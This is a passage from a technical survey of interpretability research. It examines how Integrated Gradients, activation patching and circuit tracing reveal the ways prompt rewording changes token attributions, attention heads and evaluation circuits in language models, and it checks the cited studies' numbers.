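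Setting the instruction's scores to zero also means that the 70 percent carried by the top tokens is a share of only what remains after masking, although the paper describes it as a share of the model's total evaluation signal. For example, suppose the difference between the two logits is 2.0 higher for the full input than for the baseline, with 1.5 of this due to the instruction and 0.5 to the text being labeled. If the top tokens carry 70 percent of the text's share, they account for 0.35, or 17.5 percent of the total.

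The zero baseline may also distort the scores. Liu and colleagues found that it led IG to favor the earliest tokens in a small Llama model. The test-like prompts often open with "Task:", so the same bias could inflate the score of a formatting cue. The risk is probably smaller here because the instruction comes first, so much of the bias would fall on it instead. Repeating the analysis with another baseline would be a simple check.

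### Which findings rest on Integrated Gradients

*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) also uses IG, to find words that make models respond defensively to harmless requests. It divides each word's IG score by the word's frequency in English to rank common words lower, but a rare word can then outrank a more influential one. For example, a word with a score of 0.50 and a frequency of one in a thousand gets 500, while a word with a score of 0.01 and a frequency of one in a million gets 10,000. The adjusted scores also no longer add up to the change in output.

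*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) used a gradient method that needs less computation. It multiplied the gradient by each token's internal vector to explain why a model rated a patient's risk as high or low. The gradient was taken of a score comparing the total probability of all variants of "HIGH" with that of all variants of "LOW", which would help when different prompts lead a model to capitalize its answer differently. The paper presents the result as an illustration, not a statistical test.

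| Study | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, Shen and colleagues | Gradient × input, gradient norm | Prompts with and without reasoning, original and reworded questions |
| Wu, Yao and colleagues | Rescaled gradient × input | Models before and after instruction tuning |
| Liu and Chu | Gradient norm × distance between vectors | Templates and small edits |
| Singh and Chaudhary | IG | Test-like and everyday prompts, two model sizes |
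| *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* | IG | A model before and after fine-tuning |
| *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* | IG divided by word frequency | Words within a prompt |

The evidence that reasoning prompts make the scores more stable and that tuned models use instruction words more widely comes from gradient methods that take less computation than IG. IG could give different results, especially where a gradient has saturated. Liu and Chu found that rewording moves a model's internal vectors apart, but they measured the distance between those vectors without using gradients. None of the IG studies measures how an unchanged word's score shifts between two wordings of the same request.

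Singh and Chaudhary's prompts would be a good starting point for such a measurement. Both versions of the card question contain "heart" and "52-card deck", but the researchers pooled scores over the whole dataset. Comparing the two versions of each task would show whether the test format only adds new words with high scores or also changes how much the model relies on the words both versions share.

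## Tracing the effect of wording to attention heads and circuits

A token score measures how much "superb" contributed to an answer, but not which attention heads carried its information to the last position. If the word's score drops under a new wording, the heads may be attending to it less, or later layers may be using the heads' output less. To distinguish these cases, researchers attribute the answer to the model's internal components, chiefly attention heads and MLPs, instead of to words.

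### Swapping one component at a time

Activation patching copies an internal result from one run of the model into another. In the film-review example, a researcher would run instruction A ("Classify the sentiment of this review as positive or negative") and store the output of every head. They would then run instruction B ("Is this review positive or negative?"), replace one head's output with that head's stored output from A, and let the rest of the model run normally.

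Suppose "positive" leads "negative" by 1.2 logits under A and trails it by 0.3 under B. With one head's output copied from A, "positive" leads by 0.6 under B. The share of the gap that this head restores is

(0.6 − (−0.3)) / (1.2 − (−0.3)) = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

A result of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that it completely restored A's lead. The results for different heads don't necessarily add up to 1. If either of two heads can restore the lead alone, both score 1, and if restoring it takes both, each may score 0 on its own. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ runs.

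Prompts of different lengths don't line up position by position, so researchers often patch only the last position or insert a head's output averaged over many prompts of one kind.

### The gradient approximation

Patching each of 1,024 heads separately takes 1,024 runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run of each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = g · (a − b),

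where a and b are the head's outputs under A and B, and g is the gradient of the target score with respect to that output in B's run. This is the same idea as gradient × input, with the other prompt's activation as the baseline. If a is (0.9, 0.1), b is (0.4, 0.3) and g is (1, −1), the estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The swap in the example actually raised the lead by 0.9.

Saturation can make the estimate close to zero even for a head that would change the answer if replaced. Applying Integrated Gradients (IG) to components, with the other prompt as the baseline, reduces this problem but takes longer. Arora and colleagues warn that gradient methods can still miss important components.

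Their own method trains a ranking of components. At each step it keeps a randomly chosen number of the top components, replaces the others with activations from a different input, and adjusts the ranking so that the kept components preserve the original answer. It leads a public benchmark for locating important components, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Components that exactly reproduced the model's preference at every set size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected components often favor the original answer much more strongly than the whole model does. The method is therefore very good at finding components that promote an answer, but it does not necessarily reproduce how the model balances them.

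A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behavior. Two components are connected by an edge when one adds something to the residual stream that the later one takes as input. Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in both. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 75 have 125 distinct edges, so they score 75/125, or 60 percent.

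### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used patching to study why some wordings of a task work better than others. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give only examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On an antonym task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts.

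They translated each head's output into words with the logit lens, which converts a vector from an earlier layer into logits the same way the model converts its final vector. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one head in layer 16 produced "cities" and "towns" for both of the prompts above. The head can't have copied these words from the second prompt, which doesn't contain them. When the task was to name the company behind a product, the same head produced "companies".

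Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. It qualifies for a style of prompt if this happens in at least 10 percent of cases. Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 percent of these heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly.

The researchers tested whether the heads do the same job in both styles by averaging their outputs over many prompts and inserting the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". An average over many countries contains information about the task but not about a particular answer. When multiplied by a suitable factor, the averages raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they came from examples or from any of several wordings of the instruction. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's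 currency, did not have this effect. The heads recovered between 10 and 90 percent of the model's performance, depending on the task.

The heads also help explain why some prompts fail. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer. This comparison may be partly circular, because the researchers selected heads that were active on correctly answered prompts. They got better evidence by inserting the heads' average output from successful prompts into failed ones and scaling it up, which corrected some of the failures.

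However, scaling can push a head well beyond its normal range. In a coding test, moderately amplifying the heads that produce "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90 percent of the time, while amplifying them more strongly made it repeat the word "Python". The corrections therefore show that a stronger task signal can correct an answer, but not that a weak signal caused every failure.

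Some prompts fail because they suggest a second task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the product's maker. The second example also fits the task of naming the product's country, and the model output "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous prompts like this one weakened the attention heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the other.

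### Whether instructions and examples use the same heads

An earlier study seems to contradict the 73 percent overlap. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, also averaged each head's output over successful prompts. They inserted the average into an uninformative prompt, such as one whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured

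effect = p(correct answer, with the average inserted) − p(correct answer, without it).

They then took the 20 heads with the largest effects for each style. In the two Llama-3.2-3B models they tested, instructions and examples shared seven of these heads. In the two Llama-3.1-8B models, the two styles shared only four, which is still far more than the average of 0.4 that two random sets of 20 out of 1,024 heads would share.

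The two studies can both be right because they selected heads differently. Yang and colleagues chose heads by the meaning of their output, while Davidson and colleagues chose them by the size of their effect. A head can write "cities" under both styles without being among the most influential heads for either. Yang and colleagues also chose heads separately for each task, whereas Davidson and colleagues looked for heads with large effects across about 50 tasks and would probably not have selected one that helps only with questions about cities.

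The fixed cutoff at 20 also exaggerates the difference, since a head that ranks 18th with examples and 23rd with instructions counts as not shared. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation. On tasks where lexical task heads recover only 10 percent of performance, most of the performance must come from other heads, which may well depend on the style of the prompt.

### Why a head attends where it does

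*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces what caused a change in attention weights between two wordings by applying IG to a single attention weight. The target score is the weight from one position to another instead of the model's answer, and IG assigns credit for it to earlier components rather than to words.

This works because the vector at each position is a sum of what earlier components wrote there. A head's score for a token, before the softmax, is therefore also a sum, with one part from each component. Let c(i, j) be what component i adds to the score of token j, after the usual scaling. The credit of component i for the weight on token s is

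IG(i) = ∫₀¹ p(s) × [c(i, s) − Σ p(j) c(i, j)] dt,

where the sum covers all tokens j that the head can attend to, and p(j) is the attention weight on token j when every score is multiplied by t. At t = 0 all the scores are zero and the head attends equally to every token. At t = 1 the weights are the real ones.

In a simple case, the last position can attend only to "thin" and "superb", and three earlier components affect the scores:

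| Component | Adds to the score of "thin" | Adds to the score of "superb" | IG for the weight on "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 | +0.57 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | +0.38 |

The credits sum to 0.38, the difference between the weight on "superb" (0.88) and the equal share (0.50), as completeness requires. Y gets no credit because it raises the scores of "superb" and "thin" equally.

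The full method further divides each component's output into the separate directions that the head can read. It analyzes the reading position separately from the positions being read. It then removes contributions, starting with those given the most credit, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the example, removing X leaves scores of 2 and 1, and the weight on "superb" drops from 0.88 to 0.27. Repeating the process for the heads that made the removed contributions traces a circuit back through the model.

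IG has fewer problems here than when it scores the words of a prompt. Its path stays inside one softmax, so the model never processes half-erased text, and the baseline, equal attention, has a clear meaning. The result explains why a head attended to a word but not whether that attention affected the answer, so Franco and colleagues start from components that directly affect the answer's logits.

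### One head, two ways of finding the name

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They varied the order of the two names and used 15 wordings, for example starting with "While" or "Then". In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed more, smaller groups that followed the wording. Findings about how a paraphrase affects one model's internals may therefore not apply to another model.

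One late head in GPT-2 moves the correct name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the opening pair. When it comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and the late head responds to that signal. When it comes first, the signal would point to the wrong person, and the late head relies on more general cues about repeated and parallel structures.

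This head's attention map would look much the same in both cases, with a high weight on the correct name. A token-level IG score for the name could also be the same. The two cases differ in how the head finds the name, which can be seen only by tracing the circuit.

The labels are less certain than the circuits because a language model wrote them. In an automatic test, 63 percent of the labels for GPT-2's signals fitted the text that activated those signals better than random text, compared with 31 percent for the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, so parts of each circuit are missing.

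### Rewording a judge's instructions

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary paraphrasing. It traces the circuits that models use to rate texts from one to five, using a form of attribution patching that scores edges, the connections between components. An edge's score is the gradient at the receiving component multiplied by the change in the sending component's output between two inputs, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The gradient is that of the expected rating, which is the sum of the five ratings, each multiplied by its probability.

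They then reworded the instruction and traced the circuits again. "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." A second version also renamed the labels in the prompt, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:". For comparison, they split the original data into halves and traced a circuit on each. Taking the 100 strongest edges, the overlaps were:

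| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Reworded, with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
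| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording an instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. Their main example is the last of Qwen's three tasks, where the 200 strongest edges overlapped by 74.9 percent. They call the overlap between halves a ceiling, which was 65 to 70 percent in this case.

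The conclusion is about right on average, since the mean overlap across the six rows is 65 percent for the halves and 62 percent for the reworded instructions. But in four of the six rows, rewording changed the circuit more than resampling did. The overlap for reworded instructions can also exceed the overlap between halves, because the two halves contain different examples, and each has fewer than the full dataset, so their circuits differ partly through sampling noise. The original and reworded prompts contain the same examples, which should make their circuits more alike. Tracing both wordings on separate halves would be a fairer test.

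Renaming the labels had a larger and more consistent effect, lowering the overlap in every row. The components changed less than the connections between them. At least 38 percent of components overlapped in every comparison, even with new labels and only the 50 strongest edges.

### Changing the form of the answer

Feldhus and colleagues also compared circuits for giving a rating with circuits for making the same judgment as a classification, using labels such as yes or no. They call the shared part the "latent evaluator" and the remaining parts "task formatters". Of 17 heads they analyzed in Gemma-3-12B on the grammar task, three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the classification circuit.

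They propose that the model forms one stable judgment and that inconsistencies arise when the formatters turn that judgment into an answer. To test this, they recorded the evaluator's activations on a prompt that deserved the top rating and inserted them into the model's run on a classification prompt that would normally get a negative answer. If the evaluator encodes the judgment, the answer should become positive.

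In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped at least 99 percent of the answers on four tasks and 66 percent on the fifth. In the other models it usually failed. In 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task, fewer than half of the answers flipped. In Gemma-3-27B, the share of flipped answers ranged from 0 percent on grammar to 97 percent on sentence similarity.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to formatters that don't accept the inserted pattern. As evidence, they show that a more targeted intervention on the evaluator still changes the output. They mention that the failures could also mean the evaluator represents judgments differently in each format. The theory is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B but not yet for the other models. A more direct test would check whether the evaluator's state is the same for both outputs when a model's rating and label disagree.

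### Sentence construction

Huang and colleagues also patched between different forms of their political statements, including passives, clefts ("It is the certificate that …") and negations. They measured how far the answer moved with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability shifts and how many points it moves along the seven-point scale. If a rewrite moves all the probability from 3 to 5, the distance is 2. If patching reduces the distance to 0.5, it has restored 75 percent of the original response.

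An answer had the wrong polarity if the model changed sides after a rewrite that kept the meaning, or kept its side after a rewrite that reversed the meaning. This happened in 0 to 27 percent of answers, depending on the rewrite. Larger models made fewer such errors, but they also took a clear side less often, and the percentages exclude unclear answers.

Copying the whole output of a middle or late layer at the last position restored most of the original response, while copying only the layer's attention or MLP output did much less. Part of this effect is inevitable because, after the final layer, the vector at the last position completely determines the next token. Liu and Chu found the same trend when they copied vectors between prompt templates. Huang and colleagues say they found places where a swap is sufficient to restore the response, not the place where the shift begins.

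The patching results also provide less evidence about paraphrase than the list of rewrites suggests. Huang and colleagues patched only the types of rewrite that caused enough changes of side, which left only negations and opposites for the two larger models. The evidence on rewrites that keep the meaning therefore comes from the two models with four billion parameters.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied larger changes in wording, such as from "Are there people?" to "How many people?" They fitted one fixed transformation from the model's internal vectors under the first question to those under the second, then applied it at a single layer to new images or texts. This moved the model's answers toward those it gives to the second question. Much of an instruction's effect on the last position therefore doesn't depend on the material that follows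 the instruction.

### Polite, toxic and random words

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one polite, random or toxic word to the end of 900 test questions and limited each answer to one token. Random words such as "banana" lowered the accuracy of all seven models, though one of the drops was not significant. In six of the seven models, random words lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic words did. GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 64.7 percent without an added word, 60.3 percent with a random one and 62.0 percent with a highly toxic one. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

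Shimgekar and colleagues drew attribution graphs, which are circuits for a single prompt, for three small open models. The nodes in these graphs are features, patterns of activity that often have a recognizable meaning. They come from transcoders, substitute networks trained to imitate the model's MLPs. For each question, the researchers called the quarter of nodes that varied least across the added words "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". On a set of science questions, the average activation of variant nodes rose by 108 percent with polite words, 155 percent with random words and 163 percent with highly toxic words.

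Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that added words, especially toxic ones, redirect computation away from stable reasoning. The large increases in the variant nodes don't establish this, because the researchers selected those nodes for changing in response to the same words. Many of these nodes probably just detect the added word. The most active features included one for "banana", which would probably be inactive without that word in the prompt, and others for insults.

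Influence on the answer is a better measure because it was not used in the selection. On the science questions, the influence of variant nodes rose by 17 percent with polite words, 55 percent with random words and 70 percent with highly toxic words. On a test of general knowledge, however, it fell with random and mildly toxic words. On the science questions, the influence of core nodes fell by 27 percent with polite words and 24 percent with highly toxic words, so toxicity does not appear to affect them more than politeness does. An irrelevant word clearly affects these models, but the evidence that its tone has a separate effect is weak.

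### How component evidence bears on token scores

None of these studies computed IG scores for the words of reworded prompts and then patched the heads that carried those words, so they offer at most an indirect check on token scores. The work of Franco and colleagues implies that a model may find "superb" in different ways under two wordings, even if the word has the same score and receives the same attention in both. A third wording might then disrupt one of those ways but not the other.

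Lexical task heads point to a limitation of token scores. When a prompt gives only examples of countries and their capitals, the model forms a representation of "city" although no token in the prompt has that meaning. A token-level method has to divide the credit for this representation among the country names, the capitals and the punctuation. A reader could not recover the task from the resulting scores, even though they may be correct.

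Feldhus and colleagues found that renaming labels in the prompt altered the circuit more than rewording the instruction did. Attribution methods often assign importance to labels and template markers, which can look like a fault in the method, but given this result, some of that importance may be real.

Agreement between the two kinds of evidence is less convincing when both rely on gradients, because both can miss a saturated component. When Feldhus and colleagues traced their circuits again with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the 200 strongest edges overlapped with the original ones by an average of 42 percent. When they reworded the instructions instead, circuits of the same size overlapped by 54 to 75 percent. Changing the attribution method altered the circuits more than changing the wording did, so a difference between two wordings is more believable if it appears with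 both methods and also appears with actual patching.
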